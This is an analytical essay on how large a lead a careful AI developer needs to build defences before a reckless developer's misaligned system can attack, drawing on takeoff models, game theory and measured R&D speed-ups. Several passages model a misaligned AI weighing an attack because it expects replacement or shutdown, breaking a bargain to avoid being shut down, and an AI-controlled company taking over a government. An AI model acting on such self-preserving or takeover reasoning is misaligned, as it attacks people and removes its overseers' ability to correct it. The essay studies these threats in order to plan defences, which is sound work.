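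A system could also make the same kind of attack thousands of times. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks has about a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one through in a thousand independent attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that, for computer networks, the chance of at least one breach depends strongly on how fast the defenders are relative to the attackers. A small improvement in the defenders' relative speed can make up for a very large increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can tolerate losing some computers, but perhaps not even one laboratory that makes pathogens.

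The problem gets harder as the number of reckless developers grows. The nearest one determines L, and the defenders also have to keep their defences up to date for those that come later.

The assumption that a defence is either complete or absent is unrealistic, partly because some defences may never be complete. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that if the list of possible attacks is finite, defenders who keep finding and repairing weaknesses will eventually cover all of them, provided that the repairs work and last. If new attacks keep appearing, defenders can eventually stop each one and still always be vulnerable to another. In that case, D would have to mean the time until the remaining weaknesses are too small to cause a catastrophe.

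An unfinished defence can still do a lot of good. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker exploiting a software flaw and a defender fixing it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender must find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everybody to install it. Four weeks after the patch ships, about 44 per cent of machines are safe. An attack at that point does a little over half the damage it would have done before the patch shipped, though the simple model would treat the defence as absent.

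In their model, giving both sides a better AI may not help the defender. By their estimates, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to produce a working exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, it needs almost twelve weeks, and the defender usually ships first. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the developer should give defenders the new model early, by about 168 days in their main example. That figure is a weak guide to how long a defence takes, because they got the underlying success rates by asking a panel of language models, and because it is a compromise between protecting users and the commercial cost of waiting.

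### Striking first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that if each AGI can either attack or defend, the leader will probably attack and the follower will probably defend. A failed attack leaves the leader roughly as well off as a successful defence would, and a successful attack permanently removes its rival. If the follower prepares an attack instead of a defence, the leader may strike first and find it unprotected.

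A careful developer could also strike first, by disabling the reckless developer's system or the data centres it runs on. In the original model, the leader always strikes before the follower if both attack. With a safety delay, the careful developer strikes at S + A and the reckless developer's system at L + A, so the careful developer goes first only if L is greater than S. In the example with D at nine months, A at two and S at four, it needs a lead of just over four months to strike first, compared with just over eleven to defend. When defence is slow and attack is quick, striking first takes a much smaller lead than defending, so it will be most tempting when defending looks hopeless.

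But the careful developer has much more to lose from attacking than the AGI in the model does. An attack would be illegal, and if the rival's data centres are in another country, it could start a war. Even the fear of such an attack might start one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against them, since they might otherwise attack to prevent it from getting one. The paper argues that reassuring them would be difficult if they are sure that the advantage is coming and that the United States would abuse it, but that the prospects are better in what it considers the more realistic case, in which they are uncertain. A government that feels threatened by a careful developer's lead could attack before the defence is ready, and then the formula's deadline of L + A would be too late.

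One reader of the model expected the leader to do even better in more realistic versions, because the leader can use its information and resources in ways that don't fit into "attack" or "defend". That seems plausible for a careful leader, which could persuade chip companies and banks to stop dealing with the reckless developer. This would lengthen L, and perhaps A, without using force.

### Retaliation and bargaining

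In the simple model, the attacker attacks as soon as it can. In a later version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it weigh the consequences. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose a misaligned system values winning at 100, a failed attack followed by retaliation at 0, and being left alone at 50. It attacks only if it thinks it has more than an even chance of winning, so the defence in place by L + A only has to make success less likely than failure. But if the system expects its developer to replace it with a newer model next month, being left alone may be worth only 5 to it, and it will attack if it thinks its chance is better than 5 per cent.

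Deterring an attack is much easier than stopping one, but less reliable. In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret AI project in time is enough to make a rational government keep to the agreement. A government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 per cent of the time. Governments have territory and citizens that others can threaten, whereas a misaligned system with hidden copies may have nothing the defenders can reach. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest designing AGIs that gain little from total victory. This would help if every developer did it, but a reckless developer is the least likely to do so.

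If fighting would harm both sides, they might bargain instead. In the formula, a deal that keeps the misaligned system from attacking for three months has the same effect as adding three months to A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the two AGIs cannot reach such deals. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that war can be rational when the two sides have reasons to mislead each other about their strength, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. A follower gains little by making concessions to a leader that will still benefit from attacking it later.

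The same difficulty arises when a careful leader bargains with a misaligned follower to gain time to finish the defence. Once the defence is ready, people could safely shut the misaligned system down, and it presumably knows this. Unless they can convince it that they won't, it has a reason to break the bargain and attack while the defence is still incomplete.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that misjudgements and broken promises are especially likely between people and AGIs, partly because it is hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents could also help parties keep their promises by serving as commitment devices, which carry out agreements under complicated conditions. It warns that the same ability would make threats more credible and so help with extortion. The case for leaving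 bargaining out of the basic condition seems fairly strong, since a careful developer would be unwise to count on a deal that nobody yet knows how to enforce.

### Not knowing who is ahead

The simple model assumes that both AGIs know which of them is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty about this favours defence. An AGI might be sure that the gap is six months but think it is as likely to be behind as ahead. If it is behind, its attack is less likely to succeed, and it may be attacked itself while it has no defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AGIs less certain of their position.

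This advice is only partly good for containment. A misaligned system that doesn't know how strong the defenders are may hesitate, but the defenders need a good estimate of the lead, L, and secrecy can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose a careful developer believes it is twelve months ahead, which is just enough in the example that requires eleven. Its rival has kept its best system private for five months, so the true lead is only seven. The misaligned system can strike in month nine, four months before the defence is ready.

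*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this kind of secrecy mathematically, as a delay before a company's rivals can see its new capabilities. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before the others respond, and gain more by breaking an agreement to slow down. The most helpful kind of uncertainty would be one-sided, where the defenders know what the misaligned system can do but the system is unsure about them. A careful developer that can't arrange this should plan for the shortest lead that is reasonably likely.

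### Why takeoff time cancels out, and when it returns

The length of the takeoff, T, drops out of the simple model because both systems go through the same takeoff. Whether it lasts two weeks or two years, it delays the attack and the defence equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

It returns if the two sides take off at different speeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment might make systems slightly less capable, and they suggest giving each AGI its own takeoff, attack and defence times if this matters. The lead at the start of takeoff then has to satisfy

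L > S + D − A + (careful takeoff time − reckless takeoff time)

If the careful developer's takeoff lasts twelve months and the reckless developer's lasts eight, the required lead in the earlier example rises from eleven months to fifteen. Those fifteen months shrink to eleven by the time the careful developer's system has finished its takeoff. If the takeoffs lasted twelve days and eight days, the same proportional difference in speed would cost only four days of lead. (Safety work that the careful developer does during takeoff should count towards S or towards its takeoff time, but not both.)

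Bostrom claims that a takeoff which starts slowly and then speeds up helps the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree, because in their simple model a finished defence holds however strong the attacker is. They concede that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of winning depended on how capable the two systems are when they fight. One formula they suggest gives the leader a chance of C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower use in the conflict, and m determines how much an advantage in computing power affects that chance.

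Nobody knows the right value of m, or whether the formula fits conflicts between AIs. But the formula can illustrate the effect of speed if we assume that m is 1 and use effective compute in place of computing power. A three-month lead then gives the leader a 64 per cent chance of winning when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a 99.7 per cent chance at ten times that speed.

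## How takeoff speed changes the lead that is needed

In 2019 Kokotajlo tried to estimate how much the speed of progress changes the lead that is needed, by comparing AI with the industrial era. He asked what lead would give a decisive strategic advantage, which is more than a careful developer needs, but he also had containment in mind. He hoped that a project with aligned AI and the power to take over the world would choose instead to help, for example, the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

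His argument had four premises:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a power 30 years ahead of everybody else in technology could have conquered the world.
2. AI will bring progress like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 3 to 0.3 years would then be worth as much as 30 years used to be.
3. Leads of about that size are common in technology, so one AI project could well have one when the takeoff begins.
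4. That project could keep its lead for several years by keeping its discoveries secret.

Kokotajlo took the speed in the second premise from Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff. He concluded that even if Christiano was right, there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to dominate the world. The shortest of these leads, 0.3 years, is less than four months, so a careful developer that took four months for safety work, as in the earlier example, would use up all of it.

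### Would thirty years have been enough?

Kokotajlo compared countries from different times using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least that far ahead of the world of 30 years earlier.

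Warships were one of his main examples. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Later designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. He also pointed to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly beat much larger empires. He thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

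In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added the more recent case of the 1991 Gulf War in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

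One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that the Germany of 1939 would have failed in 1910 because it depended on the trade and industry of its own time. The reader argued that Europe in 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel, so the German tanks would have advanced only until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and reorganised its economy within a year or two, but he later accepted that the reader might be right. The same reader noted that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan despite its overwhelming advantage over defenders whose serious weapons came mostly from a war that had ended in 1989. Another reader pointed out that better warship designs gave no country a lasting advantage, because every country with good shipyards soon built the new type.

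The premise looks fairly strong for defeating an army and much weaker for controlling a country afterwards. Containment could resemble either, since disabling a known data centre is more like the Gulf War, and hunting for hidden copies of an AI on rented computers is more like Afghanistan. The objection about fuel also applies to AI, because a developer whose system designs weapons or medicines 30 years ahead of their time still has to make them in today's factories.

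This also casts doubt on the second premise. *Against racing to AGI* reports that the political scientists Ding and Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If AI speeds up design tenfold but production much less, a three-year lead will be worth less than a 30-year lead was in the industrial era.

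### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo supported his last premise with a simple model in which each project can use every public discovery and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore knows the most, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. Because it discovers secrets slightly faster than its rivals, its advantage grows. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they depend on people and institutions. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

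A few months later he realised that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating one after the other on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered three seconds before the second, it is still three seconds ahead when both are on the motorway.

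Suppose two cars start from the same place three seconds apart, and both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later, but the second still passes every lamp post three seconds after the first. Similarly, if two projects follow the same path and keep all their discoveries secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

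In practice, projects share a lot of what they learn. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. Research then becomes ten times as fast. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader stays three years ahead, but three years are now worth 3,000 ideas. That equals 30 years of progress at the old speed, so by the first premise the leader could dominate the world. If most ideas are public, the leader's advantage might grow only from 300 ideas to 330, and a follower gaining 1,000 ideas a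 year would gain that many in four months.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common, but he thought the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. It is harder for anybody to get far ahead when the research is more widely spread.

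Kokotajlo thought one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This is a guess, and his model doesn't establish what share is needed. One reader pointed out that spying and leaks could still lag behind the technology, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was not sure it would help enough.

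The lead needed depends partly on what drives the takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that power will by default concentrate in one company or country if AI improves mainly by writing better AI software, but that many countries and industries will take part if the feedback also runs through chip design and production. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, which is close to Kokotajlo's case of shared progress.

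*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect even a small lead to become permanent. They expect AI systems to take over AI research completely, so that the speed of progress depends only on how good a developer's AI is. The leader would then pull away faster and faster until nobody could catch up. They are right that the gap in capability would grow if little is shared. But a follower on the same path would still reach each level of capability the same number of months after the leader, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it.

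### Companies and countries

Christiano objected to the original argument for a different reason. A company that hoards its inventions should fall behind competitors that sell theirs and use the money to make more. A company could avoid this by having more computing power than all its competitors combined, but it would then account for a large part of the world's spending. Christiano thought something that big would be better described as a coalition of states.

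Christiano was much more willing to believe that a country could pull ahead than that a company could. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress sped up. A large country already has an army, factories and a big share of the world's computers, so it doesn't have to grow nearly as much as a company does.

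Another reader noted that Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from the histories of large countries, whereas an AI project would first have to grow enormously. Christiano made the same point in 2014 about a team with a billion-dollar budget. AI companies have grown a lot since 2019, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

Kokotajlo answered first that a government could tax a booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would then not need to sell anything. His second answer was that small groups sometimes take control of much larger ones. He roughly estimated that Cortés landed in Mexico with less than one hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, but Cortés ruled it three years later. Kokotajlo imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty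 tricks, rather than by fighting it.

A country might also gain a decisive advantage peacefully. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether economic growth after AGI could accelerate so much that the leading country's economy outgrew all the others combined. It sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Christiano's view suggests that a careful company trying to contain a reckless developer's AI would do better to work with a government than to try to outgrow its rivals alone. His view is less reassuring about the misaligned system itself, because if Kokotajlo is right that small groups can take over large ones, a reckless developer's share of money and computers is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI could become.

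### When growth keeps accelerating

If progress is steady, a given lead in months always gives the same ratio of capability. If progress keeps accelerating, the ratio grows, even though the lead in months does not. In an extreme case, a system's capability is proportional to

1 ÷ (T − t)

where t is the present date and T is some date in the future. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and capability shoots upwards. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. It happens when doubling a system's capability makes further progress four times as fast. In exponential growth, doubling it makes further progress only twice as fast.

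Suppose a follower is on the same path three months behind, so its capability shoots upwards three months after T. When the leader has x months left until T, it is 1 + 3/x times as capable as the follower. In the table, the leader's capability a year before T counts as 1.

| Time left until T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
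| 1 month | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 week | 52 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 1 day | 365 | 4 | 92 |

In the last month the follower improves by only about a third, while the leader becomes roughly 30 times as capable. Someone comparing the two systems a year before T would have seen a 25 per cent difference and might have thought it unimportant.

Less extreme growth produces a similar pattern. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it reaches the halfway point on his scale after about 15 months. The first six months cover about a tenth of the distance, and the last six cover about 70 per cent. A developer six months behind at the end of that takeoff would still have most of the distance to cover, unless it had caught up by copying.

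Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several possible ceilings on the growth of AI capability, including the limits of a type of chip, a type of algorithm or the available training data. He also emphasises how long each round of improvement takes. If designing and training a better system always takes some minimum time, growth can become very fast but not infinitely fast. He thinks AI capability might grow exponentially at human speed, accelerate until it is growing exponentially at machine speed, and then level off.

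On that path, the ratio for a three-month lead would rise, perhaps from 1.8 to 316 as in the earlier conversion table, and hold steady for a while. It would fall to 1 once the leader levelled off and the follower caught up.

Suppose growth in the hyperbolic example stops at a ceiling of 100 on the table's scale. The leader gets there about four days before T, when it is 26 times as capable as the follower. A month later it is still about 18 times as capable, and after two months about nine times. The follower then makes most of its progress in a few weeks and reaches the ceiling three months after the leader. By then the leader needs to have built a lasting defence or stopped the follower, because it will no longer have an advantage in capability.

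The careful developer reaches every level of capability, including the one at which a system becomes dangerous, three months before the reckless developer, so the acceleration doesn't lengthen the lead, L, in the condition for containment. It helps the careful developer only if a more capable system can finish the defence sooner.

A longer takeoff may give defenders little extra time. Gan repeated his calculations with a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18. After a two-year pause, a follower that secretly broke the agreement would catch up in 5.8 months with the longer takeoff and 5.7 with the shorter one. He assumed the same initial lag and catch-up time in both cases, so the result may not hold if a longer takeoff also changes those figures.

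### What does not speed up

A better AI can find security holes, design vaccines and draft laws more quickly, but parliamentary votes, cell growth and users' installation of patches won't speed up as much. Defence time therefore falls in a fast takeoff, but by less than research time does.

The earlier example needed a lead of more than 11 months, which is a safety delay of four months plus a defence time of nine, minus an attack time of two. Suppose AI can speed up the research, which makes up three months of the safety delay, six of the defence time and one of the attack time. The rest depends on people, institutions and physical processes, and takes as long as before.

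If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the safety delay falls to 1.3 months, the defence time to 3.6 and the attack time to 1.1, so the required lead falls from 11 months to 3.8. But at that speed, 3.8 months of research produce as much progress as 38 months did before. If the research becomes a hundred times as fast, the required lead falls only to 3.1 months, which produce about 26 years of progress at the old speed. The required lead stays above three months however fast the research becomes.

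Whether a faster takeoff helps the careful developer therefore depends on Kokotajlo's distinction between ideas and time. Suppose the developer starts 12 months ahead and research becomes ten times as fast. If it keeps its discoveries secret and stays 12 months ahead, it has about three times the lead it needs, so it could lose about two-thirds of that lead and still have its defence ready in time. If nearly all progress is shared, its lead may shrink to 1.2 months, and the defence will be more than two and a half months late.

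The required lead also depends on the kind of attack. An attack that needs only computer work speeds up fully, so the attack time falls from two months to 0.2 months. The required lead is then 4.7 months instead of 3.8. A fast takeoff is therefore most dangerous when the attack is digital and the defence involves many people or a lot of manufacturing.

Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, compares views of takeoff by how much physical technology would advance in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old pace. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On a typical fast-takeoff view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while batteries, materials and robots hardly improve. Within days or months, it then develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, progress can't accelerate that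 much until AI has automated the physical production of chips and other equipment, which takes years and leaves visible signs.

On the fast view, a careful developer could have an extraordinarily capable system while the world's factories, hospitals and governments are still much as they are now. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it put its holder centuries ahead in weapons. Defence may be hardest in the months before those new technologies exist, because the attacker's software will have improved enormously while the defenders are still using old equipment.

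Institutions can be slow to respond to new weapons. Governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature 23 years after the first atomic bomb. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, including the atomic bomb and biological weapons, arrive within a decade. With technology moving ten times as fast, governments would have had to open the treaty in a little over two years to keep pace.

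Ord also worries that recursive self-improvement would speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than safety research or society's capacity to respond, even if the growth curve kept its shape and AI progress was simply ten times as fast. He adds that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A careful developer could test its defences against such systems in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it might not get a serious test before a real attack.

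Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion about safety work from a very different political position. He thinks the leader may have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He also thinks a lead of one to three years would be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the explosion were rapid. But a six-month pause would use up a lead of a few months before the leader could rely on its systems.

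### Slow, moderate, fast and sudden takeoffs

Suppose the takeoff amounts to ten years of progress at the old speed. It lasts ten years if research doesn't speed up, one year if research becomes ten times as fast, and about five weeks if a hundred times as fast. The table applies the example above to these three cases and to a sudden jump. The numbers depend on the invented times in that example, but the pattern should hold whenever part of the defence work can't be sped up.

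| Takeoff | Lead demanded | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, ten years | 11 months, or less if defenders start early | All the work takes as long as before, but people can begin with weaker AI |
| Moderate, one year | 3.8 months | AI shortens the research but not the human and physical work |
| Fast, five weeks | 3.1 months | Almost all the remaining time is human and physical work |
| Sudden jump | More than the safety delay plus the time to build a defence or stop the rival, less any attack time that helps, all counted from the jump | Earlier systems give little protection and perhaps no warning |

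The slow takeoff requires the longest lead if no defence work is done in advance, but it is probably the easiest for defenders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view in which AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, so people have years to watch developments, develop safety measures and adapt their laws. If the defenders finish eight months of the defence work in advance, the required lead falls from 11 months to three. However, rivals also have years to copy, and a larger number of reckless developers may reach dangerous capabilities.

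In the fast case, the required lead is longer than the takeoff, so a careful developer with just enough lead would finish its takeoff almost two months before the reckless developer's began. Those two months would be a good time to stop the reckless developer's project. In the moderate case, the takeoff lasts much longer than the required lead, so the two takeoffs would overlap.

A fast takeoff can also be hard for outsiders to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes rapid progress inside laboratories that has no immediate effect on the economy because companies have not yet deployed their best systems. A government that needs three months to act might therefore start late, and D would have to include that delay.

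Unlike a fast takeoff, a sudden jump is hard to predict from ordinary progress, which gives little idea of when it will come or which developer will make it. If one unexpected discovery turned a useful research assistant into a vastly superhuman system within a day, a developer a year ahead on every existing test might have been no closer to that discovery than its rivals. Kokotajlo's opponents thought such jumps in technology were very rare, and the gradual improvement of AI so far somewhat supports this view.

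If the careful developer makes the jump first, its useful lead lasts until the reckless developer makes the same discovery, which might take years if the idea is obscure and stays secret, or days if somebody leaks it. If the reckless developer makes the jump first, a lead in ordinary capability will probably help very little, because the defenders would have to rely on whatever they had already built. This is a reason to start on defences that take a long time to build, such as stocks of protective equipment, before anybody knows how fast the takeoff will be.

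## How self-improvement by the reckless developer's system could erase a lead

If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the better AI should gain the most, so it isn't obvious why a follower would catch up. Developers on the same path at the same pace stay the same number of months apart, as in Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars.

To catch up, the follower has to improve faster than the leader. This can happen because the leader holds back. A careful developer may stop for safety work, keep people in charge of decisions that its AI could make sooner, or spend chips on defence that it could have spent on research. It can also happen because the follower, or the follower's AI, finds a better method that the leader doesn't have or won't use. (Stealing or copying the leader's work closes a gap too, but it doesn't require any self-improvement.)

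### How long catching up takes

If both sides grow steadily, the time the follower needs to draw level is

time to catch up = gap ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

with the gap in doublings of capability and the rates in doublings per month. Take a leader that is six months ahead and doubles its capability every six months. The gap is one doubling. A follower that doubles every three months gains 1/3 − 1/6, or one-sixth of a doubling, each month, and draws level in six months. A follower that doubles every month gains five-sixths of a doubling each month and needs only 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

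The formula is simpler if the lead is measured as the number of months since the leader passed the follower's present level. A follower that improves k times as fast as the leader catches up after lead ÷ (k − 1) months. It reaches the leader's present level sooner, after lead ÷ k months. The table shows both times for a six-month lead.

| Follower's speed relative to the leader's | Reaches the leader's present level after | Draws level with the leader after |
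|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 2 months | 3 months |
| 6 times | 1 month | 1.2 months |

For containment, the middle column usually matters more. A misaligned system becomes dangerous when it can carry out a catastrophic attack, whether or not the careful developer has advanced further by then. In the earlier example, with four months of safety work, nine months to build the defence and two months to prepare the attack, the careful developer needed a lead of more than 11 months. If it passed its rival's present level 12 months ago, it may think it is safe. But a rival that improves twice as fast reaches the dangerous level in six months and can attack in month eight, while the defence is not ready until month 13. Against that rival, the careful developer would need a lead of more than 22 months.

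A small advantage in speed, on the other hand, takes a long time to erase a lead. A follower that is 20 per cent faster needs two and a half years to close a six-month gap, which gives the careful developers plenty of time to notice.

A faster follower keeps improving after it catches up, and so overtakes the leader. Two months after catching up, the follower whose capability doubles every month is more than three times as capable as the former leader. A defence that was good enough against an equal might then fail.

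### When better software produces better software

The formula assumes steady growth, but a self-improving system's growth might accelerate. It could do this by making or buying more chips, which is slow and fairly visible. The more worrying possibility for a careful leader is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on the chips it already has.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a system to a given level. The time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year.

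As in Bostrom's account of takeoff, improvements may get harder to find, but each one also makes the AI better at finding more. Progress accelerates by itself if, counting both effects, a 1 per cent rise in the AI's efficiency makes new improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster.

Put another way, the question is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this a rate of return and finds that progress accelerates if it is above one, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling of effort takes less time.

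This example assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it does, and that the first doubling takes six months. With a return of two, the next three doublings take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, so efficiency grows sixteenfold in a little over 15 months from the start. With a return of exactly one, every doubling takes six months. With a return of a half, the next three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing and the explosion ends.

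The return depends on how hard the research is, so it should be much the same for both developers. If the follower can start an explosion, the leader could have started one earlier, so an explosion helps the follower catch up only if the leader chose not to let one run. For instance, a careful leader might limit its AI's part in research so that efficiency keeps doubling every six months, while a reckless developer one doubling behind lets its system improve itself with a return of two. The reckless developer draws level after about 14 months, and four months later its software is four times as efficient as the leader's. The steady formula would predict that it never catches up, because at first it is no faster than the leader.

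Historical evidence suggests that software progress would not accelerate without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. They cite two studies of software and AI algorithms, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (Forethought, 2025), which also estimated that past discoveries alone don't accelerate further progress. So the case for an explosion depends on how much AI adds to the research.

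Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to estimate whether the acceleration of AI research could sustain itself. In their model, it does if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but they think the gain has been rising lately and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They describe the calculation as rough, and it relies on AI engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work.

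Even below the threshold, the leader benefits from its better models. The best closed models are about eight points ahead of the best open-weight ones. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, research with the closed models would be about twice as productive as research with the open-weight ones. However, a reckless developer that can rent the leader's model also gets much of this benefit, so the leader keeps an advantage only through models it has not released.

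The need for human work may also limit the acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability* distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more automated researchers, from gains in capability, which let those researchers take over tasks that only people could do before. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people eventually limit the speed of research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, even unlimited AI labour makes research only ten times as fast. Capability gains alone raise this limit but don't provide enough automated researchers to reach it.

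Self-improvement is one area where recklessness could make a developer faster. A careful developer has good reasons to keep people involved when its AI designs the next AI, but a reckless developer can remove them as soon as the system seems competent, which raises the limit on how fast it can improve its AI.

But a misaligned system that builds its own successor has an alignment problem too. If it cannot ensure that the successor shares its goals, it may prefer to make itself more efficient or run more copies of itself, which is probably safer for it but may be slower. Nobody knows how much this would hold it back. The system might not care whether its successor shares its goals, or it might find aligning a successor easier than people find aligning AI.

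Rapid gains in AI research don't necessarily bring equally rapid gains in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad abilities that most effects on the world depend on. A follower could match the leader on tests of AI research and still be well behind at designing a pathogen. Defenders couldn't rely on this gap, but it means that a follower catching up in AI research would give them early warning before its system caught up in more dangerous areas.

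### The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic

The best direct evidence about this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

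Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the present acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

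These findings surprised some well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised. He argues that a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the data from released models but not the data from internal ones.

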